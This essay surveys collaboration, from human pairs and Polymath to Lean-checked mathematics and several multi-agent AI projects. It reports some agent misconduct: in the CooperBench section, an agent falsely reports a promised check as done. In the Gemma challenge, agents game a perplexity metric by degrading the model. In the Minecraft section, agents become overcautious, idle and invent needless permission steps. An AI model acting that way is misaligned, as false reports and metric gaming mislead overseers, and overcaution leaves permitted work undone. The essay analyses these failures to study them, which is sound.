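The pair does worse than its better member if the weaker member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the better one's. The table sets the better member's sensitivity to 1. Its last column shows √(s₁² + s₂²), the sensitivity a pair could achieve if the partners also knew how reliable each of them was.

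| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that also knows each partner's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

A listener who hears "I'm sure" can't tell from that how often the speaker is right when sure. The experiments supported this. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better member, but when the researchers added visual noise to one person's display, pairs tended to do worse than the person with the clear view. Pairs still benefited from talking when nobody told them whether their answers were correct. The benefit disappeared when they could see each other's choices but couldn't talk.

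The pairs in that last result may have needed only a way to communicate confidence, rather than language. Asher Koriat (2012) had people who never met answer similar questions alone and rate their confidence. He then matched them into pairs and took the more confident person's answer. These pairs also did better than their better member. On questions that most people got wrong, however, they did worse, because the more confident person was usually wrong too. So for a choice between two displays, confidence ratings can replace a conversation, much as prices can in a market.

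Real pairs have to put that number into words. In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues analysed what pairs said during the visual task. People adopted a lot of each other's vocabulary, but copying in general did not improve their joint answers. Pairs did better the more they settled on the same expressions for how sure they were, so that one person's "fairly sure" could be weighed against the other's "no idea". This is a correlation, and pairs who cooperated well for other reasons may also have been quicker to settle on common terms. If the shared expressions did help, that would explain how ordinary talk can serve the same purpose as Koriat's ratings. Koriat gave his participants a scale with instructions for using it, while Fusaroli's pairs had to make their own from everyday phrases.

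## Mathematicians working in a language that a machine can check

The pairs in the striped-patch experiment had to agree on one answer at a time. People who build a mathematical proof together have to agree on much more, because a proof can run to hundreds of steps and one false step can ruin it. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Equational Theories Project* that mathematicians usually collaborate in groups of fewer than ten, who share a lot of background knowledge and check one another's work. Two projects have tried to involve many more people. Polymath, which began in 2009, used ordinary mathematical prose in blog comments. The Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, required every result to be written in Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check.

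### Proving a theorem in blog comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. Large groups could already handle work that comes in separate pieces, such as searching for big primes on thousands of PCs. Gowers asked about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes him in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*.

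Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On a three-by-three board, each square has a two-digit label giving its row and column. A label with a wildcard x in place of one or both digits describes the line of squares you get by replacing x with 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The label 2x gives the row 21, 22, 23, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal doesn't count as a line. A player can mark six of the nine squares without completing a line, but marking seven always fills a row. Labels with n digits describe a board with n dimensions and 3^n squares. According to the theorem, anyone who marks a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

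Mathematicians already had a difficult proof using methods from a distant field. Gowers wanted an elementary one, or at least an explanation of why the approach he had in mind would fail. His ground rules encouraged people to think in public. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes one of them: "It's OK for a mathematical thought to be tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect." Ideally, each comment would add a single "quantum of progress". Barany (2010) adds in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* that Gowers asked people not to go away and calculate on paper, though they didn't always comply.

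A blog sorts comments by time rather than by topic, so comments about any one approach were soon scattered among hundreds of others. To keep the discussion coherent, participants wrote summaries, some of a whole line of attack and some of just a few comments, and put background material on a wiki. Combining the contributions therefore required people who had read most of them.

The Polymath project drew 27 people, about 800 substantive comments and 170,000 words in 37 days, according to a Nature article by Gowers and Nielsen quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). One of the first to reply was a high school teacher from Arizona. In *The Polymath project* (2009), Nielsen found 23 people with notable contributions in the project's timeline. But Gowers said the number of contributors had "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

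Mathematically, the project did better than Gowers had hoped. In about six weeks, the group found a new proof of the full theorem, which also covers boards with more squares along each side. The proof used a different approach from the one he had suggested. Writing it up took about six months.

It was not a massive collaboration, however. Gowers concluded that people had to understand the big picture to make even a small contribution. Nielsen, in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, pointed to the effort of following the conversation, which grows with the number of people talking, much as in Brooks's law. He contrasted this with open-source software, where newcomers can read the current code without knowing the discussions behind it and can start by fixing a small bug from a public list.

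### Why some later projects stalled

Later Polymath projects had mixed results. According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants, several started as actively as the first, but then ran into obstacles that nobody could get past, and too few people stayed interested to keep the discussion going. Short contests went better, probably because everyone knew the problem had a solution. In one, 27 people solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 74 minutes. The format is also still used for training. *CrowdMath* (2026) reports that since 2016, high school and undergraduate students have worked on unsolved problems in public forum threads with the help of mentors, and that several of these projects have led to journal articles.

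Polymath8, which began in 2013, succeeded partly because its participants found a way to divide the work. Yitang Zhang had just proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 70 million apart, and the project set out to lower that number. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, recalls in Polymath's retrospective that ten minutes of work could set a new record. Soon five groups were working like a "factory production line". Two improved estimates of how primes are distributed, and a third combined these estimates. A fourth converted the result into a number, k, and the fifth converted k into a bound on the gap.

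| Who | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Zhang | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath8, first phase | 4,680 |
| James Maynard | 600 |
| Polymath8 with Maynard | 246 |

The last group needed only the value of k, not the reasoning behind it, just as Hayek's manufacturers need only the price of tin. Unlike a price, though, k could be wrong, and nobody could tell from the number alone.

The table also shows a limit of the group. Its members were very good at improving an argument, but both new arguments came from individuals. Maynard's was simpler than Zhang's and avoided many of the technicalities that the group had spent months on.

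### Twenty-two million questions about equations

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It concerns operations that combine two things into one, as addition combines 2 and 3 into 5. Here x ◇ y means the result of combining x with y. A law is an equation that holds whatever the letters stand for. Two examples are the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, under which order makes no difference, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, under which grouping makes no difference. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

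Rock-paper-scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x meets y, and let x ◇ x be x. Order makes no difference to who wins, but grouping does:

- (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors
- rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock

A proof that one law implies another must cover every possible operation. For example, under the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, all combinations give the same result. In particular, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, so the constant law implies the commutative law.

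There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. Each could imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. The project's goal was to prove or disprove each one.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the proof about the constant law looks like this:

```
theorem constant_implies_commutative (G : Type*) [Magma G]
    (h : ∀ x y z w : G, x ◇ y = z ◇ w) :
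    ∀ x y : G, x ◇ y = y ◇ x :=
  fun x y => h x y y x
```

1. **The statement** takes up the first three lines. G is any collection of things with an operation ◇, which mathematicians call a magma. The sign ∀ means "for all", and h is a name for the assumption that the constant law holds. The third line is the claim.
2. **The proof** is the last line. It takes any x and y and applies h with y in place of z and x in place of w, which gives x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For longer proofs, people often use tactics, which are small programs that work out some of the steps.
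3. **The check** begins when Lean translates the proof into a much simpler core language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the rules, the assumptions and earlier theorems. If the last line ended in "h x y x y", it would prove only that x ◇ y = x ◇ y. That is not the claim, so Lean would reject it.
4. **The plan** for a long proof is a document called a blueprint. It breaks the theorem into lemmas, or intermediate results, and explains them in prose. It also links each lemma to its Lean statement and shows which lemmas depend on which.

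A tactic, an AI tool or a careless person may produce a wrong proof, but this does no harm as long as the kernel rejects it. Errors in the kernel are rare but do occur, so the project also ran its proofs through a separate checker.

### Who settled what

More than fifty people contributed. The organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a website for shared code, and anyone could claim one by leaving a comment. Software prevented two people from holding the same task. When someone submitted a proof, Lean checked it automatically and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the shared collection.

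Computers settled most of the false implications by trying small examples. Rock-paper-scissors obeys the commutative law and the law x = x ◇ x, but breaks the associative and constant laws, so it rules out four implications. Bolan and colleagues report a search through all 4.3 billion operations on two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these operations refute more than 96 percent of the false implications. Five elements allow about 3 × 10^17 operations, too many to search, so participants looked for promising families instead, such as x ◇ y = ax + by.

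They proved the true implications mainly with automated provers, programs that derive new equations from given ones until they reach the goal or a contradiction. Only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. The others follow by chaining (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) or by reversing the order of every combination.

By 16 October 2024, only 362 implications were still unknown. Settling the rest and putting every proof into Lean took until 14 April 2025. To refute around two dozen false implications, people had to tailor a construction to each one, often with help from the provers. The hardest question was whether x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) implies x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). It doesn't, but showing this took several months, and several people wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

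The publicly available language models of the time helped little with the mathematics. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one equation, but participants mostly used the models to write code for displaying the results.

About 37 percent of the implications turned out to be true. The participants also asked which implications hold for operations on finite sets. One of these implications, along with its mirror image, was still unresolved in December 2025, and they suspect it is false.

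One mathematician with the same software could probably have settled most of the 22 million implications. The hard cases are better evidence that the group helped, because no single method worked for all of them and different people knew different techniques.

### Using a proof without trusting its author

In Polymath, somebody had to read and judge a comment before anyone could build on it. Bolan and colleagues point out that human moderators could not have done this for over twenty million statements. In their project, people could use a result once Lean had verified its proof, even if the proof was unreadable and came from a stranger or a program, and they only had to understand the statement. Programmers use tests for a similar purpose, but a test covers only the cases it runs.

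Fixed statements also let people work on different parts of a proof at the same time, even when one part depends on another. If a theorem needs a difficult lemma, one person can try to prove the lemma while another uses its statement to prove the theorem. Lean allows this by accepting the lemma provisionally and flagging it as unproved. If the lemma turns out to be false, the second person's argument is still correct, but it doesn't establish the theorem.

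Mathematicians have always built on lemmas that other people proved. But in prose, two people may have slightly different versions of a lemma in mind and not notice until they put their parts together. In Lean, the mismatch causes an error.

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project could therefore work on a few implications with one technique and ignore the rest. Gowers had hoped for this division of labor but not achieved it. Lean was one reason for the difference, and the choice of problem was another. Gowers had deliberately picked a problem that doesn't split up, while Tao's consisted of 22 million implications and required little advanced mathematics. Nobody has tried the same problem with and without Lean, so how much each factor mattered is unknown. The hardest implication was closer to a Polymath problem, and contributors had to revise its blueprint and Lean code together through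 several rounds.

### What machine checking costs

Someone has to translate every idea into Lean, including steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious. Before translating a proof, people may also have to decide how to define its basic concepts. When Tao and others formalised the recently proved polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, they spent much of the first few days on these definitions. The Equational Theories Project used simpler concepts, but its maintainers still had to review definitions, repair the automation and help people who got stuck.

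The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If someone typed the commutative law as x ◇ y = x ◇ y by mistake, Lean would accept a proof that every law implies it. Only a person who compares the definition with its intended meaning can catch this error. Participants made a related mistake when they left out or misplaced "for all" in the input to an automated prover. This changed what their assumptions meant, and the prover produced false proofs of the implication that is still open. Translating these proofs into Lean would have exposed the error, provided the assumptions were stated correctly there.

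Some of the software around Lean also has to be correct. Checking all 22 million implications would have taken too long, so Lean checked only 10,657 true ones and 586,925 false ones. Programs that nobody has formally verified then derived the rest from these.

A checked proof may also teach people very little. Many of the provers' proofs assume the opposite of the claim and combine equations until they reach a contradiction, without giving a reader any sense of why the claim is true. Bolan and colleagues suspect that using provers early made them miss more interesting proofs. In one case they developed a substantial theory about an equation before anyone found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They would not have developed the theory if the counterexamples had come first. This loss would have mattered even more in Polymath, because Gowers already knew that his theorem was true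 and wanted a proof that people could learn from.

### What people still had to discuss

Most contributions to the Equational Theories Project began in an online chat, where people suggested techniques, asked for help and discussed what to try next. One newcomer introduced the others to a method for reducing expressions to a standard form. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, but they gave others something to correct and translate. The blueprint, which is largely in prose, is the only complete record of the group's techniques.

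People needed ordinary language for these exchanges because an idea is often useful before anyone can state it exactly. Under Polymath's rules, tentative and even wrong comments were welcome. Mathematicians can write an exact but unproved conjecture in Lean, but not a hunch that some method might work if someone found the right way to use it.

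## AI agents writing one program together

Unlike a Lean proof, a program can satisfy every rule of its language and still do the wrong thing, so programmers also test it on particular cases. Since 2025, researchers have had groups of AI agents work on shared code, from pairs adding two features to more than a hundred agents trying to speed up one language model.

### Two agents and two features

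*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents each add one feature to the same program. The programs are 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Human programmers wrote the features and tests, and made sure that one version of the program could contain all the features. But the features often overlap. In one task, one agent makes images editable while the other adds backups, and both need to change the code that saves an image.

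A task goes as follows:

1. Each agent gets its own copy of the program and a description of its own feature. It can't see its partner's copy or description.
2. The agents work at the same time. Each can take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file, running a command or sending its partner a message in plain language. The partner sees the message at its next step.
3. When both have finished, the researchers merge the two copies with git, the standard software for combining programmers' changes. If both agents changed the same lines in different ways, there is a merge conflict. A small language model fixes trivial conflicts, such as different indentation. Any other conflict means that the pair has failed.
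4. The researchers run the tests for both features on the merged program. The pair succeeds only if both features pass.

For comparison, a single agent had to build both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent alone. The gap was similar for MiniMax-M2 and smaller for two Qwen models, which did much worse to begin with. Averaged over the models, pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often than single agents.

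Γ, the ratio that Fan and colleagues propose, was about one half for the best models. It might have been even lower with equal resources, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could do more in total than a single agent. But Khatua and colleagues compared success, not speed, so the pairs may have finished sooner.

Pairs fell furthest behind single agents on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination. On the hardest tasks, single agents mostly failed too, so pairs could not do much worse.

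Larger groups did even worse. In a small trial with 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, three agents 46.5 percent and four agents 30.0 percent. Part of this decline may occur because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of working as in the pairs, success would fall to about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that agents in larger groups also interfered with each other more.

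Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, which they say usually become more productive when someone joins. Late software projects are a counterexample, since Brooks observed that adding people to them makes them later. A fairer comparison would give pairs of human programmers the same tasks without letting them see each other's code.

All five models came out in 2025, and much stronger ones have followed, so the 25 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a pair would succeed today. The reasons the pairs failed may stay relevant for longer.

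### Why messages did not help

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which were split about evenly among plans, questions and updates. But removing their ability to send messages did not significantly change the success rate for any model.

Messages helped most of the models avoid merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4 percent, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names, and they sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. These are correlations, and agents may have asked more questions when they were already in trouble.

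Two agents can avoid merge conflicts and still write code that doesn't work together. Suppose one agent writes code that sets a waiting time in seconds, while the other writes code that reads it in milliseconds. Because they edit different lines, git merges their work without reporting a conflict, but the program waits a thousandth of the intended time. Khatua and colleagues describe a similar failure in which two agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use. They call agreement about who edits which lines spatial and agreement about values semantic, and the agents were much better at spatial agreement.

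To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent said what it would add and where. The other carried on as if that code would not exist. |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at certain lines and then reported that it was done. The check was missing from the merged program. |
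| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

The percentages are rough because there were only 50 runs, and sorting the runs into categories took some judgement. But in the largest category, the agent received the necessary information and failed to act on it, so better messages alone would not have fixed the problem.

Khatua and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Developers train language models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users sometimes try to mislead them. A CooperBench agent can't verify what its partner says about the partner's copy of the program, so it may rely on what it can see instead. The second row of the table complicates this hypothesis, because agents that doubted their partners were sometimes right to.

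The researchers also found a few pairs that coordinated well. Some divided the features or lines between them, and both agents confirmed the split. In other pairs, one agent proposed two complete plans, each stating exactly who would do what, and the other only had to pick one. These agents made their messages easy to act on. Since agents evidently can do this, Khatua and colleagues hope training can make it more common.

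An easier remedy would be to let the agents see each other's code. Human programmers who share a project usually merge small changes often, so they find misunderstandings within hours or days. CooperBench merged the two agents' copies only once, after both had stopped working.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents merged their work constantly. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those in CooperBench, and had no internet access.

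Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. It can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processors. It also passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard C compiler test suites and can compile the video game *Doom*.

The agents had no leader and no way to send each other messages. They coordinated through a repository, which is a shared store of a project's files and their history:

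1. An agent looks at the current state of the project and picks a task, usually the most obvious next problem.
2. It claims the task by adding a small text file to a folder called "current_tasks". The name of the file describes the task, for example "parse_if_statement". If two agents try to claim the same task, git accepts the first claim and the other agent has to choose something else.
3. The agent does the work in its own copy of the project. It then fetches the other agents' latest changes, resolves any conflicts, adds its own changes to the repository and deletes the text file.
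4. The session ends, and a new one starts in its place with an empty context window.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Because a new session remembers nothing, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. An agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had already failed, which saved the next agent from repeating them. This is close to stigmergy, except that the traces contained English and code.

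Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. An agent works to pass the tests, so if they are wrong, it solves the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents. Thousands of lines of output would have filled an agent's context window, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest in a file that the agent could search. Agents would also spend hours running tests because they have no sense of time, so he gave them a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Different agents got different samples, which together covered all the tests.

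### When every agent finds the same bug

When hundreds of separate tests are failing, each agent can work on a different one. But the Linux kernel was a single test that either passed or failed. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. In Amdahl's terms, the part of the job they could do in parallel had shrunk to almost nothing, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

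Carlini got round this with GCC, an established C compiler that could already build the kernel. His test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, an agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and test again to narrow down the cause. If the agents' compiler had mishandled one file out of 1,000, halving the number of suspect files each time would find it in about ten attempts. Each agent started with a different selection, so they found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further round of tests.

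The agents could therefore work in parallel only after a person had found a way to split the problem, and his method relied on GCC, a finished program that already did the same job. A team writing a new kind of program would have no such program to compare with.

Carlini gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because language models often write new versions of functions that already exist. Others made the compiler faster, improved the code it produced, reviewed its design or wrote documentation. All the agents ran on the same model, so any of them could have done any of these jobs, and the benefit came from making sure that each job was assigned to an agent.

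The agents' compiler still needs GCC to compile the old-fashioned 16-bit code that starts Linux on an ordinary PC. That code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the version their compiler produced took up more than 60. Even at its best setting, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisation turned off. Towards the end, Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. In *22nd February 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison took from the review, among other points, that designing and maintaining a program become more important when AI automates the writing of code.

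The project is good evidence that a group of agents can build something large, but weaker evidence that a group is necessary, because Carlini did not run one agent for the same 2,000 sessions. If all 16 agents were busy throughout, a single agent would have needed about 32 weeks, perhaps less because it would have had no teammates to clash with. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier versions of Claude, and the previous one, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile real large programs.

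### A hundred agents speeding up a language model

Carlini controlled all of his agents, but the Gemma challenge was open to anyone who wanted to send one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran it with the Google team behind Gemma, a family of small language models, to make one of these models generate text faster. In six days, more than 100 agents exchanged about 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions. The model's speed rose from roughly 100 tokens per second to 492.

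The agents belonged to strangers, so they needed some protection from each other. Each could write freely only in its own storage space. It had to post messages and share files through a server that allowed only a few fixed operations, so no agent could delete another's work or change the instructions. The instructions set out the goal and the rules but left the agents to organise themselves.

The agents soon began announcing what they were working on, recruiting others, and labelling each submission with the earlier ones it built on. Some had little computing power, so they did background research and fixed code while better-equipped agents ran the experiments. This division of labour had a firmer basis than the special jobs in Carlini's project, because these agents actually differed in what they could do.

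The fivefold gain in speed came partly from making the model worse. To prevent this, the organisers had set a limit on the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a given text, in this case text from a larger Gemma model. The fastest submission removed some of the model's layers and part of its vocabulary and still stayed within the limit. But it scored 40 points lower than the original model on one set of exam questions and 15 points lower on another.

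Some agents objected on the message board that others were gaming the measure, called for stricter tests and limited themselves to changes that did not harm the model. The organisers then also tested the top submissions on the exam questions. The fastest solution that did not harm the model reached 315 tokens per second, about three times the original speed.

Part of that gain came from changing how the software ran the drafter, a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check. Before each round of guesses, the software ran a warm-up over many positions in the text. The agents realised that the drafter needed only one of these positions, and that processing it was the same as an ordinary guessing step. They moved that step into the main loop and had the graphics processor run the whole loop from a single command.

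The message board also had drawbacks. The agents quickly settled on a few approaches and neglected others, such as rewriting the software that runs the model. The organisers suspected that the agents were reluctant to explore, or that newcomers read the early messages and took up the same ideas. If the second explanation is right, the newcomers behaved like the ants that kept to a long branch after a shorter one had opened. It would also mean that a shared record can make a group's members less independent, and Condorcet's argument relies on their independence.

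Nobody gave a hundred isolated agents the same task, so it is unclear how much sharing contributed. The best of almost 500 attempts would probably have been good even without it. The labels showing which submissions built on which are better evidence that the agents accumulated progress than the quality of the best submission.

Messages also burden whoever reads them. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding agents to a system changes what is in each agent's context and how far its budget goes. Agents in the Gemma challenge posted long messages so often that people struggled to follow the discussions closely. The organisers are considering separate channels so that agents could follow the topics that concern them instead of reading everything.

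### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Agents can also send messages instead of working. In October 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build things and avoid monsters at night. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes what the agents did in three hours when their only instruction was to build a thriving civilisation.

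The 50 agents began by cutting down nearly every tree within reach in 90 seconds. According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, whose name was at the top of the directory. She became their leader without an election. Then night fell and monsters killed 22 agents. These agents came back to life at once and lost only their equipment, but the whole group became very cautious. After the third night, Ada told the others to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks."

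From then on, the agents spent much of their time on administration. They kept a ledger of food rations and asked each other for permission to do minor jobs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. An agent called Bram wrote to 11 others for string to make a fishing rod. He eventually killed a spider to get the string himself, but by the time the rod was ready he was too hungry to walk to the water.

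The 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every 90 seconds. Some of the messages dealt with real problems. When Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, another agent picked it up and ate it, so the colony decided to hand over food in labelled chests instead. But 85 later messages still warned agents not to throw things.

The messages may not explain the colony's failure, because food was scarce and fear of the monsters kept the agents indoors. This was also a single run with a single model. The experimenters have since started a colony of 25 agents, but these run on a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so any difference in the outcome could come from the model as well as from the smaller number of agents. Y Combinator's team recognised the behaviour from coding agents, which also fixate on one step or role and become too careful when something looks risky. In another of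 the team's games, messages clearly helped. A software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks, and the GPT agents worked out ways round it and told their teammates, while several Claude agents on the other side concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

### Messages, code, tests and rules

The projects relied on different things to keep the agents' work together:

| Project | What the agents shared | How they could tell whether the work was good |
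|---|---|---|
| CooperBench | Messages | They could test only their own copy; the tests of the merged program came after they had finished |
| C compiler | Code, claimed tasks and notes | Tests throughout the project |
| Gemma challenge | Messages, files and results | Measured speed and a limit on perplexity, later also exam questions |
| Minecraft colony | Messages, plans and a ration ledger | Hunger and deaths, but no measure of "thriving" |

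The models and tasks differed too much for the table to show which method is best, but the first two rows differ in how agents could discover misunderstandings. If an agent in Carlini's team misunderstood a teammate's code, a failing test could reveal the mistake, and any agent that saw the failure could fix it without knowing who had caused it or why. A CooperBench agent had to learn about the mistake from a message and believe it. Tests can therefore replace a lot of conversation, as Lean does for mathematicians, though less reliably.

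Claiming tasks through files worked for a similar reason. Git enforces a claim, while a promise in a message works only if the agent that made it keeps it. However, git compares only names, so it could stop two agents from both claiming "parse_if_statement" but not from fixing the same kernel bug under two different names.

All of these projects relied on language. Carlini's agents sent no messages, but they wrote their notes and task names in English and the compiler in Rust, a programming language. A new session could join the project only because it could read the notes, task names and code. For this kind of work, a shared written record seems to matter more than conversation.

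Conversation mattered most when the tests were wrong. In the Gemma challenge, a model that had become much worse at answering questions still met the perplexity limit, and no agent could have shown this just by submitting a faster solution. Someone had to explain what was wrong with the measure and persuade the others, or at least the organisers, to change it. In the compiler project, Carlini did this work by watching for mistakes that his tests had missed and writing new tests.

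## Ten thousand AI agents on one mathematical problem

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather.

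The group was far larger than Carlini's team of 16 or the Minecraft colony of 50. Nobody knew in advance how to split up its task, which made the task more like Polymath's than like the 22 million small questions of the Equational Theories Project. The result therefore looks like strong evidence that a large group can do what one agent can't, though how strong depends on what the other 9,999 agents added, which OpenAI has not measured.

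### Which version of the problem OpenAI solved

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a tiny parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it, so the equation is Newton's second law. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

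Friction evens out differences in speed, so a fluid that starts out moving smoothly might be expected to go on doing so. The alternative is a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules, but the equations ignore molecules. The Clay Institute's official description offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the prize problem:

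| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Repeats in every direction | Smooth | The same |

OpenAI says its agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner. Its centre shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the total energy stays finite. This doesn't refute A or B, which concern a fluid with no outside force. It is still unknown whether such a fluid can blow up.

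The problem remains hard even when an outside force is allowed. Anyone can choose a motion that blows up and use the equation to work out which force would produce it, but that force will usually blow up as well, which proves nothing interesting. The difficulty is finding a motion whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

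Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already come close. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion into a cascade that blows up, although no single layer does so by itself. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 they had used this approach to prove blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction.

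### Eighty-eight hours

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and considered it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. They decided to try it on all the open prize problems, a few other important ones and some easier ones.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents in the same group could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D, so the agents could not all work in the same direction.

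One of the easier problems was whether a fluid without friction or any outside force can blow up. The agents unexpectedly proved that it can. OpenAI says "nearly 100" of them worked together on this proof for about 50 hours.

This result led OpenAI's researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and include the Euler solution in their prompts. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and turn them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance. Codex did much the same job as the Polymath participants who wrote summaries, but for groups that could not have read each other's work.

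The proof was ready on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs. If each message went to a single recipient, at most about 5 percent of those pairs could have been in direct contact, even if all the messages came from this one group. OpenAI has not described who wrote to whom. Divided among 10,000 agents, the totals average about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, each sent a message about every 20 minutes, compared with every 90 seconds in the Minecraft colony.

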